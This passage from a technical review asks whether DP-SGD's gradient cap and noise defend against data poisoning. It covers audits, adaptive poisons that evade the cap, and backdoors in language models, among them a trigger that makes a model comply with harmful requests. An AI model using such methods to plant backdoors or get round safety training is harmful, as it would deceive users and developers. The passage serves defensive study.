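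Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, found that DP-SGD stopped this attack only with enough noise. The attack's success rate fell from 90% to 77% at a noise level of 0.01, and to 1% at 0.05. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) and *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022) also report low success rates for the attack, with large losses in accuracy. The exceptions are in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), which tested two kinds of patch and feature collision, an attack that makes poisons resemble the target in the network's internal representations.

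| Source | Attack | Success, ordinary → "DP-SGD" | Accuracy, ordinary → "DP-SGD" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borgnia and colleagues | Gradient matching | 90% → 1% | 92.08% → 81.62% |
| *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* | Gradient matching, smaller pixel changes | 45% → 2% | 94.95% → 80.71% |
| *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* | Gradient matching | 75% → 5% | 93.50% → 75.70% |
| *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* | Sleeper Agent, a backdoor with correct labels | 83.48% → 13.14% | 91.56% → 70.00% |
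| *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* | Feature collision | 100% → 85% | 91.97% → 69.78% |
| *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* | Patch of random pixels | 69.89% → 50.24% | 91.77% → 69.33% |
| *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* | Patch with a browser's logo | 79.68% → 94.40% | 91.67% → 69.24% |

The poor results in the last three rows, including the logo that worked better against the defended model, are no evidence against per-example clipping. The appendix of *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* explains that its version of DP-SGD clips the gradient of the whole batch and then adds noise. Whole-batch clipping leaves each poison's share of the step unchanged. The appendix credits this variant to Hong and colleagues, but their text describes capping each example's gradient, although a reader could easily take their pseudocode to mean whole-batch clipping.

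Some of the successful tests may also have capped only the gradient of the whole batch. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, DP-SGD took 83 minutes and ordinary training took 78. Capping each example separately usually adds more time than that. Nobile and Grohs found it about 1.3 times slower than whole-batch clipping. The small difference in running time suggests that this benchmark capped only the batch, in which case the noise provided the protection. Borgnia and colleagues' two results also suggest that the noise was responsible, since a fivefold increase in it turned a weak defence into a strong one.

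Other defences worked as well while losing much less accuracy. In the same tests by *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, removing pictures whose gradients were unlike those of the rest of their class cut the success rate of gradient matching to 2.3% and kept accuracy at 92.50%. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* cut the success rate to zero, with 91.52% accuracy, by adding noise to the pictures instead of the gradients. Part of that noise was calculated to leave the model's answers unchanged.

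The 1% attack success rate that Borgnia and colleagues measured also depended on the attacker having designed the poisons for ordinary training. When the attacker designed them to account for the noisy gradients, the success rate against the same defence rose to 40%.

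## Experiments that separate the cap from the noise

When DP-SGD stops an attack, the protection could come from the cap, from the noise, or from the privacy guarantee that the two produce together. Knowing which is useful to a defender who does not need privacy, because the noise usually reduces accuracy the most. Hong and colleagues tested the cap alone before adding noise and found that each gave some protection. *Witches' Brew* (2020), which introduced gradient matching, cites their results as evidence that noise is the key factor, but Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, suggest that the results may simply reflect the cap.

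Noise protects privacy more than clipping does. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes attempts to make four language models repeat text planted in their training data. With clipping alone, the text had to appear more often before some of the models leaked it. With noise at ε = 5, no extraction succeeded at any frequency tested. Poisoning could work differently, because a poison has to change the model enough to alter an answer, while a privacy attack needs only a detectable trace of a record.

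### Vulnerability and friendly fire

Oprea and Jagielski began by defining what a defence should achieve. Let A be ordinary training, A_D the defended version, D₀ the clean data and D₁ the poisoned data. Obj measures how well the attack has worked on a given model, and in their tests it was the model's loss on the target. They define vulnerability as

V = [Obj(A_D(D₁)) − Obj(A(D₀))] / [Obj(A(D₁)) − Obj(A(D₀))]

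The denominator is the damage the attack does to an undefended model. The numerator is the gap between the defended model trained on poisoned data and an ordinary model trained on clean data. If V = 0, the defence has undone the attack, and if V = 1, it has not helped. For example, if poisoning raises an ordinary model's loss on the target from 0.1 to 0.5, and the defended model's loss is 0.2, then V = (0.2 − 0.1)/(0.5 − 0.1) = 0.25. A value above 1 means the defended model does worse on the target than the undefended one, and a negative value means it does better than an ordinary model trained on clean data.

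Friendly fire is the harm that a defence does outside the attacker's target. Oprea and Jagielski define it as the probability that the defence raises the loss on some example or group of examples, D*, by more than a threshold T:

FF = Pr[ℓ(D*; A_D(D)) − ℓ(D*; A(D)) > T]

The training data D can be clean or poisoned, and the reported results are for clean data. Average accuracy can hide the harm a defence does. For instance, a defence that ignores every high-loss training example might do well overall but badly on rare kinds of input.

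### Privacy without a gradient cap

To test privacy on its own, Oprea and Jagielski used logistic regression with objective perturbation, which adds a random term b·w/n to the loss. Here w is the list of parameters, n is the number of training examples and b is a random vector drawn once before training. As ε grows, b shrinks and the method approaches ordinary logistic regression. They rescaled every input to length 1, which keeps all per-example gradients short in both the ordinary and private models. Any difference between the two therefore comes from the privacy method, not from a limit on gradients.

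For each target, they used a simple attack that replaced five training examples with mislabelled copies of the target. They tested it on the digits 3 and 5 from MNIST and on a version of the artificial data that Ma and colleagues had used. The ordinary model was 100% accurate on both. The table gives the median vulnerability over the targets and the median friendly fire with T = 0.1.

| Data | ε | Accuracy of private model | Vulnerability | Friendly fire |
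|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points | 0.5 | 92.0% | 4.32 | 0.31 |
| Artificial points | 1 | 95.7% | 2.00 | 0.11 |
| Artificial points | 2 | 97.5% | 1.16 | 0.03 |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 91.4% | 27.28 | 0.37 |
| MNIST | 1 | 94.9% | 16.52 | 0.28 |
| MNIST | 2 | 97.2% | 9.23 | 0.19 |

Vulnerability and friendly fire increased with privacy on both datasets. The 25th percentile of vulnerability was above 1 at every setting, so the private model did worse than the undefended one on at least three-quarters of the targets.

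Noise alone can produce a high vulnerability, so a value of 27 does not mean that the attacker had 27 times as much control over the private model. Suppose five poisons raise the ordinary model's loss on a target from 0.10 to 0.12, and the private model's loss is 0.40 with or without them. Then V = 0.30/0.02 = 15, although the poisons have no effect on the private model. The high values on MNIST probably arise largely in this way, because the attack was weak and the noise was strong. With 784 pixels and ε = 1, the random vector b typically pushes the model by about 56 along the direction of the target image, on a scale where the five poisons together can push by at most 5. Half the time the noise pushes towards the right answer, but it still raises the loss on average, because a large push the wrong way raises the loss by more than an equal push the right way lowers it. The artificial points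 have only two dimensions, so the typical push at ε = 1 is about 3.5, and the median vulnerability was also much lower.

Oprea and Jagielski reply, in effect, that if a model misclassifies a point, it does not matter whether poisoning or privacy caused the error. That is the right standard for deciding whether to add privacy noise purely as a defence, but it is less useful for judging how far an attacker can steer a model that has to be private anyway.

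They also found that the noise does the most harm to the points that are easiest to poison. For each target, they compared the damage that poisoning did to an ordinary model with the share of 250 private models that classified the target correctly. The correlation was −0.96 on the artificial points and −0.83 on MNIST, where they used the logarithm of the damage from a single poison. This is probably because poisoning and noise both harm points near the boundary between the classes, where a small shift of the boundary changes the classification. Noise added to protect these points may therefore cause the model to misclassify them.

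This is consistent with the group-privacy theorem, which compares a poisoned private model only with a clean private one. Ma and colleagues found that attacks on the same kind of model became easier as privacy weakened, the opposite of the trend in the table. Both trends can hold at once because more noise makes the private model harder for poisons to move but also moves it further from the ordinary model.

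### The cap without the noise

In a second experiment, Oprea and Jagielski trained logistic regression on the same MNIST digits with DP-SGD's cap but a noise multiplier of zero. They attacked 20 targets, again with five poisons each, and averaged the results over 25 runs. The last column shows how often the capped model did better on the target than the ordinary one.

| Cap | Accuracy | Vulnerability, 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Targets where the cap helped |
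|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 0.4 | 95.3% | −0.57 | 0.94 | 3.50 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | −0.50 | 0.24 | 2.08 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 93.0% | 0.01 | 1.95 | 5.00 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 88.0% | 1.09 | 5.67 | 21.06 | At most 25% |

With a cap of 0.2, the median target lost about a quarter as much as it did without a defence. A moderate cap might work because it mainly shortens the gradients of examples whose labels the model gives a low probability. A mislabelled copy whose label gets a probability of 0.05 has a gradient of length 0.95, which the cap cuts to 0.2, while a clean image whose label gets a probability of 0.98 keeps its gradient of 0.02. A cap of 0.05 also shortens the gradients of many clean images that the model has not yet learned well, including those that would correct the damage near the target.

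The evidence for the cap is weaker than the median of 0.24 makes it look. The 60% is 12 of 20 targets, and a fair coin gives at least 12 heads in 20 tosses about a quarter of the time. Even at this best setting, a quarter of the targets had a vulnerability above 2, so the capped model did at least twice as badly on them as the attack alone would explain. Halving the cap to 0.1 or doubling it to 0.4 removed most or all of the median benefit, and a defender would not know the best value in advance.

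Friendly fire was low by comparison, and its median never exceeded 0.03 even with T reduced to 0.01. But the percentiles leave out the worst-affected images. With a cap of 0.05, the 75th percentile of friendly fire was zero, yet accuracy fell by 7.7 percentage points, so the harm must have affected only a minority of the images.

Oprea and Jagielski conclude that clipping defends much better than differential privacy, since the private models almost always had a vulnerability above 1. But they measure vulnerability relative to the undefended model, which was 100% accurate in one experiment and 95.7% accurate in the other, so the figures from the two tables are not on the same scale. They also did not add noise back to the clipped training, so the experiment cannot show whether DP-SGD's own noise would have helped or hurt.

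Oprea and Jagielski describe their investigation as preliminary, and it used a single attack on linear models. They also mention an earlier study in which private training did help against backdoors. That study used much larger models, so neural networks may respond to noise differently from logistic regression. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020), which they wrote with Jonathan Ullman, reports that clipping makes many poisoning attacks much less effective, but that an attacker can design poisons to withstand it.

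### Noise and cap against backdoors

Razmi and colleagues varied the parts of DP-SGD in tests on ResNet-50. With the cap fixed at 1.2, more noise reduced both the backdoor attack's success and the model's accuracy with all three optimizer settings they used. The accuracy lost for a given reduction in attack success differed between the optimizers.

Their other test varied the cap but kept the noise multiplier at 5.6. This does not isolate the cap, because the noise is proportional to it. Once the cap is low enough to shorten nearly every gradient, doubling it doubles the clean gradients, the poisoned gradients and the noise together, which has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. This may explain why the results depended on the learning rate under plain gradient descent and followed a different pattern with RMSProp. RMSProp divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients,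 which largely cancels such a change.

Razmi and colleagues also tracked the loss during training. Without noise, the loss on backdoored images fell below the loss on clean images within the first few passes through the data. At ε = 1, the loss on backdoored images stayed higher. If the cap was still active in the noiseless run, it did not slow this backdoor by itself. Razmi and colleagues suggest stopping training early, before the model learns the trigger.

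### Private methods with no gradient cap

PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) did best of the voting methods in the tests. Its private form adds noise to the votes of the "teacher" models before using them to label data for the final "student" model. Each private record is used to train only one teacher and can change only one vote, so PATE can give differential privacy without capping gradients.

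Razmi and colleagues reserved 10,000 of the CIFAR-10 images for the student and divided the other 40,000 among the 200 teachers. When they poisoned half of one class, about ten of each teacher's 200 images carried the trigger, so splitting the data did not confine the poisons to a few teachers. The split still made the teachers less likely to agree on the attacker's label, so discarding disputed images removed many of the backdoored ones with little loss of accuracy. Adding noise to the votes also reduced the attack's success, but only with a large loss of accuracy, and ε was still 4 at a noise level of 175.

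They also tested label differential privacy, which protects only the labels. It suits data such as recommendation records, where a user's profile may be public but the ratings are sensitive. A backdoor depends on the link between the trigger and a wrong label, so randomising the labels might break that link.

One such method, LP-2ST, uses randomised response, which keeps each label with some probability and otherwise replaces it with a random alternative. With ten classes and ε = 1, it would keep only 23% of labels. LP-2ST therefore trains a first model on part of the data and uses its predictions to narrow the possible labels for the rest. If two classes remain, randomised response keeps the original label 73% of the time. With half of one class poisoned and ε = 1, LP-2ST reduced the attack's success from 98.1% to 39%, with 78% accuracy. ALIBI, another label-private method, adds noise to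 every label once and then uses Bayesian inference during training to estimate the originals. As its noise increased, accuracy and attack success fell roughly in proportion.

For a weaker attack on 10% of the class, Razmi and colleagues looked for the largest ε at which each method kept the attack's success at or below 1%:

| Method | Caps gradients? | ε | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
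| DP-SGD | Yes | 2 | 88.67% | 140 s |
| PATE without noise | No | No guarantee | 85.02% | 220 s |
| ALIBI | No | 2, labels only | 89.53% | 59 s |
| LP-2ST | No | 0.9, labels only | 79.9% | 58 s |

A gradient cap is therefore not necessary for resisting this backdoor. LP-2ST's result against the heavier attack also conflicts with a general reading of Oprea and Jagielski's claim that privacy noise does not defend against poisoning. If an ordinary model trained on clean data almost never gives the attacker's answer, a fall from 98.1% to 39% corresponds to a vulnerability of about 0.4 when Obj is the attack success rate. The table is weaker evidence, because the 98.1% success rate on an undefended model comes from an attack with five times as many poisons.

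### Capping and random wrong labels

Researchers developing another private training method, based on zeroth-order training, noticed by accident that the cap seemed to improve training even without the noise. Zeroth-order training adjusts a model without computing gradients directly, which saves a great deal of memory. At each step, the software picks a random direction u, shifts all the parameters slightly forwards and then backwards along it, and measures how each example's loss changes. This gives the slope of each example's loss along u. The software averages the slopes and moves the parameters along u accordingly. The private version first caps each slope, limiting it to between −c and c, and then adds noise.

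Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh (2026), in *Understanding Clipping in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, investigated this with the noise switched off. They prove that, averaged over random directions, the limit multiplies an example's gradient g by

2Φ(c/||g||) − 1

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With c = 50, a gradient of length 50 contributes about 34 and one of length 500 contributes about 40. No gradient can contribute more than 0.8c on average, so the limit acts as a smooth version of the per-example cap.

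RoBERTa, a language model with 355 million parameters, was trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When 30% of the training examples had random wrong labels, accuracy was 73.7% with the cap and 68.1% without it. The advantage disappeared when half the labels were wrong. When fewer labels were wrong, the cap shortened the gradients of mislabelled examples far more often than those of clean ones. At high rates of mislabelling, the model could no longer distinguish correct labels from wrong ones, and the gradients of both kinds of example exceeded the cap about equally often.

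A further test with 10% wrong labels gives a better idea of how much the cap helped. Adding the mislabelled examples to the clean ones lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points without the cap, from 80.4% to 77.6%, and by 1.9 points with it, from 81.3% to 79.4%, so the cap prevented about a third of the damage. But the cap also reduced the influence of correctly labelled but difficult examples, and this made the model overconfident. On unaltered data, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was about 2 percentage points without the cap and between 11 and 14 with it.

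On the unaltered data, per-example clipping raised average accuracy from 80.9% to nearly 83%, but whole-batch clipping raised it only to 81.1%. Much of the benefit of per-example clipping seems specific to zeroth-order training. When Gollapudi and colleagues trained the same model with ordinary gradients, accuracy was 87.8% without clipping, 88.2% with per-example clipping and 88.6% with whole-batch clipping. Nobile and Grohs did find a clear benefit from per-example clipping with ordinary gradients, but their data were photographs. In the zeroth-order tests, the cap also allowed a learning rate ten times higher, so it is harder to tell how much of the gain came from limiting individual examples.

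The result seems to conflict with the finding of Menon and colleagues that ordinary clipping does not make a model robust to label noise, but their theorem is about the worst case. They prove that, for a loss with its slope capped, there is a linearly separable dataset on which random label errors make the best linear model no better than guessing. The theorem does not rule out a benefit on other datasets or in larger models.

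The 50% threshold does not show how many deliberate poisons a capped model can withstand, because aligned poisons do not cancel out the way random errors do.

### Does the noise help or hurt?

These experiments show that ε is a poor guide to how well a model resists poisoning. The capped models had no privacy guarantee, and PATE did best without noise. Adding noise made simple targeted attacks more damaging in Oprea and Jagielski's experiments but weakened the backdoor in those of Razmi and colleagues.

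Noise can protect a model against poisoning without providing meaningful privacy. In tests on federated learning, *SparseFed* (2021) reports that a strict cap alone did not stop an attack, but adding a small amount of noise mostly did. The noise was far too weak for a privacy guarantee, but it still reduced accuracy by 20%. In such cases, both the protection and the loss of accuracy come from the noise's effect on learning.

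The type of attack may explain part of the disagreement. A target near the boundary between two classes needs only a small push to cross it, and random noise alone can supply that push. A backdoor requires the model to learn a new link between the trigger and a label, and noise can interfere with that learning while leaving easier, more common patterns intact. The models also differed, as Razmi and colleagues trained only the last layers of a network that already recognised useful features in photographs, so it could tolerate much noise before losing accuracy.

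A cleaner comparison would train the same model with neither cap nor noise, with only the cap, with only the noise, and with both, tuning the learning rate separately for each. Xu and colleagues came close to this design with BERT on film reviews, but whether the combination beat the cap alone depended on how tight the cap was. Comparing versions with equal accuracy on clean data would be fairer, because a defender could then see which one gives more protection for the same loss of accuracy.

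## Poisoning attacks that allow for the cap, and their use in privacy audits

Most of the attacks in the laboratory tests were designed for ordinary training, so a capped model that resists them may still be vulnerable to attackers who know about the cap. The attack that Borgnia and colleagues tested, for example, worked far better once it was redesigned for noisy gradients.

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 183 papers on defences against backdoors and found that only about 58% considered an adaptive attacker, one who knows about the defence and adjusts to it. The share was about 67% among papers from security conferences and 55% among those from AI conferences.

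### Staying small or coming in numbers

An attacker can get around a cap by using poisons whose gradients are already short and all push the model in the same direction, or by adding more poisons. In the tests by Hong and colleagues, the attacks with several poisons got past the cap in the second way. Limits on whole updates in federated learning have a similar weakness. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hammer and Anvil* that any such limit loose enough to permit learning also lets through malicious updates that stay close to the honest ones.

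Ali, Nepal and colleagues (2020), in *HaS-Nets*, tried the first approach with a low-intensity backdoor. Its labels train the model only to favour the attacker's class, rather than to be certain of it as in an ordinary backdoor attack. A modest preference is enough because a classifier outputs whichever class scores highest, and training for a modest preference produces a shorter gradient. The attacker controlled a small part of the training data but did not know the network's design or the defence's settings.

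They tested the low-intensity backdoor against gradient shaping, with a cap of 4 and a noise level of 0.01, on a small fully connected network. The attacker poisoned 600 Fashion-MNIST pictures. Conventional backdoors succeeded 10% to 20% of the time, while the low-intensity one reached 63%.

Ali and colleagues suggest that the smaller gradients survived the clipping. This can't be the whole explanation, because a long gradient still has length C after clipping, so in a single step it pushes at least as hard as a shorter gradient in the same direction. The low-intensity poisons may have pushed in a more useful direction, or kept pushing for longer. The success rate also varied widely between passes through the data, so the 63% figure is less reliable than it looks.

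The conventional backdoor did better on a convolutional network. Ali and colleagues attribute this to the noise, which drowns out short gradients more easily than long ones. A noise level of 1 stopped the backdoor when 1% of the training pictures were poisons, but when 3% were, the backdoor succeeded 85.9% of the time. An attacker who can't keep gradients short because of the noise may therefore still succeed by using more poisons.

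### How a backdoor can measure privacy

An attack that works despite the cap can also test a privacy guarantee. The ε that comes with DP-SGD is an upper limit on how much the model can reveal, and the true figure might be far lower. In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea used poisons to find a lower limit, a procedure called a privacy audit. It goes as follows:

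1. Make a second copy of the training data in which k poisons replace k of the records.
2. Train many models on the clean data and many on the poisoned data, with fresh randomness each time.
3. Apply a test to every model that fires if the model looks poisoned, for example if its loss on the poisoned example is below some threshold.
4. Compare how often the test fires in the two groups.

Group privacy limits how well any test can tell the groups apart. Leaving δ aside, if the test fires with probability p₀ on clean runs and p₁ on poisoned runs, then p₁ can be at most e^(kε) × p₀. Rearranging gives

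ε ≥ ln(p₁/p₀)/k

Suppose the test is positive in 60% of runs with four poisoned examples and in 5% of clean runs. Then ε is at least ln(12)/4, or about 0.62. A developer's claim of ε = 0.5 would be false, because at that ε four poisoned examples could raise the rate from 5% to at most 37%.

The auditor only estimates p₀ and p₁, so the bound has to allow for sampling error. If the 60% and 5% come from 500 runs of each kind, the auditor can state with 99% confidence only that ε is at least about 0.48. With a single poison, even a perfect test, which fires in all 500 poisoned runs and none of the clean ones, shows only that ε ≥ 4.54. Demonstrating an ε of 8 would take about 16,000 runs of each kind.

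Dividing by k makes large attacks nearly useless for audits. If 500 poisons raise a backdoor's success rate from 1% to 98%, they prove only that ε is at least 0.009. Auditors therefore use a few poisons, which may be too few to change any of the model's answers. For this reason, the test uses the loss, which is a finer measure than accuracy, as Gupta and Oakley (2021) point out in *CY 7790 Lecture 17*.

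### The gap in 2020

Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea first tried an ordinary backdoor, a white square in the corner of Fashion-MNIST pictures. When they capped gradients but added no noise, they never measured an ε above 0.11 with this attack. Training without noise has no finite ε, so the figure was low because the attack was weak. An auditor who used only this attack might have concluded that the cap alone gave excellent privacy.

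They then designed a backdoor for capped training. Its poisons push the model in a direction where the clean data vary least, so the effect is easy to detect even without long gradients. Suppose four capped poisons can push a model by at most 4. That push would go unnoticed in a direction where clean runs typically differ by 20, but it would be obvious where they differ by only 1.

The tests used T-shirts and trousers from Fashion-MNIST, aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, and 10,000 records from Purchase-100. They covered logistic regression and a small neural network on each dataset, and the reported results are the best from using one, two, four or eight poisons. On Purchase-100, a neural network with a proved ε of 4 had a measured ε of 0.46, compared with 0.04 from a standard membership inference attack. In most cases, the proved ε was less than 12.3 times the measured ε. For the Fashion-MNIST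 network, the ratio fell to between 4.2 and 7.7 when every run started from the same parameters.

The cap had an effect that the proved ε does not reflect. The table gives the measured ε for the Fashion-MNIST network, whose training accuracy was 96% to 98% at every setting.

| Starting parameters | Proved ε | Cap 0.5 | Cap 1 | Cap 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same in every run | 4 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
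| Same in every run | None (no noise) | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Random, usual spread | 4 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Random, usual spread | None (no noise) | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.79 |

With random starting parameters and a proved ε of 4, cutting the cap from 2 to 0.5 reduced the measured ε by a factor of almost seven. A likely reason is that the poisons' effect and DP-SGD's noise both shrink with the cap, while the random differences between starting parameters don't. A tighter cap therefore makes the effect smaller relative to those differences. When every run starts from the same parameters, only the noise can mask the effect, so the cap makes little difference.

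This is some evidence that a tight cap protects against poisons even without noise, but the effect depends on the training. On Purchase-100, where training was longer and the learning rate higher, the starting parameters mattered less. With noise at a proved ε of 4, the cap had little effect there too.

### Narrower gaps, and a correction

Later auditors tried to make audits tight, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) informally defines as measuring an ε close to the proved one. Tight audits are useful for finding bugs, because an audit that normally measures a tenth of the proved ε will miss a programming error that makes the true ε five times the proved value.

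Several audits came close, but some of the apparent progress came from a statistical error. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, found that many auditors tried several thresholds on the same models and reported whichever gave the largest ε, which exploits lucky fluctuations. In simulations where the true privacy level was known, the resulting bounds were too high up to 19.4% of the time, when the rate should have been at most 5%. The 2020 audit avoided the problem by choosing its threshold on one set of models and measuring ε on another.

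Dorseuil and colleagues repeated the main audits and recalculated their results with valid methods. These are the averages for a proved ε of 4:

| What the auditor does | Original calculation | Best valid calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds four copies of a poison designed for the cap (the 2020 audit) | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Inserts gradients and watches every step | 3.11 | 1.84 |
| Inserts thousands of gradients into a single training run | 2.69 | 2.13 |
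| Picks the worst starting parameters and sees only the final model | 3.47 | 2.74 |
| Inserts gradients and sees only the starting and final models | 3.31 | 3.01 |

The gap at this setting has therefore narrowed from a factor of about 4.5 to between 1.3 and 2.2, although the audits used different models and data. At higher values of ε, the valid results were even closer to the proved values. The audit with access to every step reached 75% of a proved ε of 16, down from 88% before the correction.

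*Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) gets 63% to 84% of the proved ε from one training run with 5,000 planted records, without choosing a threshold. Its method can also detect programming errors that earlier audits missed. One error it tested was adding noise scaled for a cap of C/2 while training with a cap of C, which halves the true noise multiplier.

Most of these auditors have powers that an ordinary poisoner usually lacks, such as dictating an example's gradient at every step or choosing the model's starting parameters. The tight audits show that, against an attacker with such powers, the proven ε is not far above the true privacy loss, so a better proof is unlikely to lower a worst-case ε of 8 to 1. DP-SGD may still be considerably more private, and harder to poison, than its ε suggests when attackers can only submit data.

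### Reading a gap

The same experiment can measure both privacy and resistance to poisoning. If the test is positive whenever the model gives the attacker's answer, then p₁ is the attack success rate and p₀ is how often a clean model makes the same mistake. In the worked example, four poisons raised the chance of the attacker's answer from 5% to 60%, and those two rates also give a bound on ε.

The two measures can still rank attacks differently, because ε depends on ratios. If a single poisoned example raises the chance of an error from 0.01% to 1%, ε must be at least ln(100), or 4.6, but the attack is of little use to most attackers. An example that raises the chance from 40% to 90% does more damage but gives a weaker bound. The best bound in that case comes from the chance of no error, which falls from 60% to 10%, so ε is at least ln(6), or 1.8.

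When the measured ε falls well short of the proved ε, the proof may be loose, the attack may be weak, or the audit may have too few runs. With four copies of a poison and 500 runs of each kind, even a perfect test can't give an ε above 4.54/4, or 1.14. When Dorseuil and colleagues repeated the 2020 audit at a proved ε of 8, the original method gave 0.94, so even a perfect attack would have left most of the gap between 0.94 and 8.

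Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, reported a gap between proved and measured ε that is harder to interpret. They trained networks with a proved ε of 10 and audited them with the backdoor from 2020. The measured ε was 2.93 on CIFAR-10 and 3.46 on MNIST. They then added a filter that discards the five most suspicious examples in each class after every pass through the data, judging each example by the largest entry in its gradient. The measured ε fell to zero on both datasets, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 71.02% to 70.86%.

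The proved ε was still 10. Modi and colleagues proved that the guarantee still holds with the filter, but they could not prove a stronger one. They conclude that either the filtered models are more private than the theory predicts or auditors need stronger tests.

They tried to build a stronger test by designing an image to evade the filter. The best version lasted about 17 of the 100 passes on average before the filter removed it, and the audit still measured zero. But when an attacker could insert gradients directly and added 500 identical ones just below the filter's cut-off, the audit detected them as easily with the filter as without it.

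## Tests on language models and on federated learning

Most of the models in these poisoning tests are small by current standards. BERT, the largest that Xu and colleagues tried to protect, has 109 million parameters, whereas current language models have billions. Developers usually pretrain these larger models on a huge collection of text, mostly from the web, and then fine-tune them on a much smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. An attacker could poison the data used in either stage.

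### A backdoor in a model with three billion parameters

In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) tested DP-SGD against a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with about three billion parameters, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The training set, SST-2, has 67,349 examples. They used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones.

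The attacker inserted the meaningless word "cf" at a random place in some of the training examples and gave those examples the same label. The attack succeeded on a test sentence if the model gave that label when the sentence contained "cf". The figures are averages over five runs.

| Poisons | Success, no defence | Success, ε = 8 | Success, ε = 1 | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, ε = 8 | Accuracy, ε = 1 |
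|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 95.9% | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 95.9% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 96.2% | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 95.9% | 93.8% | 88.1% |

Private training at ε = 1 almost eliminated the backdoor when the attacker had 67 poisoned examples, but had practically no effect on it when the attacker had 3,367. An ordinary model trained on clean data was 95.8% accurate. The privately trained model was 5.7 percentage points less accurate than that in the first case and 7.6 points less accurate in the second.

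With private training at ε = 1, the attacker needed about 673 poisoned examples for an even chance of success. Without a defence, the attacker needed somewhere between 6 and 67, so private training raised the number at least tenfold, though 673 examples are still only 1% of the dataset.

Waheed and colleagues explain the pattern by group privacy, the guarantee that weakens as more records change together. They describe the 67 poisons as a few outliers that the cap and the noise can suppress, and the 3,367 as a group whose gradients share a direction, so that limiting each record's influence does not contain them. Their account of the larger group fits the arithmetic of aligned poisons. But group privacy cannot explain why the defence worked against 67 poisons, because at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 the theorem from Ma and colleagues gives no guarantee for 13 or more records.

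The level of privacy also made little difference. Raising ε from 1 to 8 divides the theorem's minimum number of records by eight, yet the success rate with 67 poisons rose only from 2.0% to 3.6%. If the other settings were the same, the noise was much weaker at ε = 8, so something other than the noise probably provided most of the protection.

A rough calculation supports this. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, a record that pushes the model in one direction as hard as the cap allows every time it appears would shift the parameters by about 0.27 standard deviations of the accumulated noise in that direction. Sixty-seven such records would shift them by about 18 standard deviations, far too much for the noise to hide. Either the poisons' gradients were much less aligned than the calculation assumes, or the capped push was too weak for the model to learn the trigger before training ended. Waheed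 and colleagues tested only the complete DP-SGD method, so their results don't isolate the cap's effect.

They also tested ONION, a defence that deletes words which another language model scores as out of place. It kept the attack's success rate between 6.8% and 8.3% regardless of the number of poisons, and lowered accuracy by roughly two points. Private training at ε = 8 did better than ONION against 67 poisons, with the same accuracy of 94.2%, but ONION did far better against 673 or more. However, such a filter can easily detect an isolated "cf", and a trigger made of ordinary words in a natural order would presumably be harder to detect.

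### 250 documents

An attacker may need very few poisoned samples to attack a model during pretraining. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Half of the models received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The others, all from the two smallest sizes, received half or twice that amount.

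The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each contained a normal excerpt, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size and failed with 100. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text gave it no noticeable protection, even though 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

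This is probably because clean text, like the clean images in other backdoor attacks, does not contain the trigger, so adding more of it does little to counter the backdoor.

These backdoors may not last, since further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor in a related test. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that some backdoors in models of up to 4 billion parameters survived later stages of training, but with low success rates.

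### What a cap might do against a fixed number of poisons

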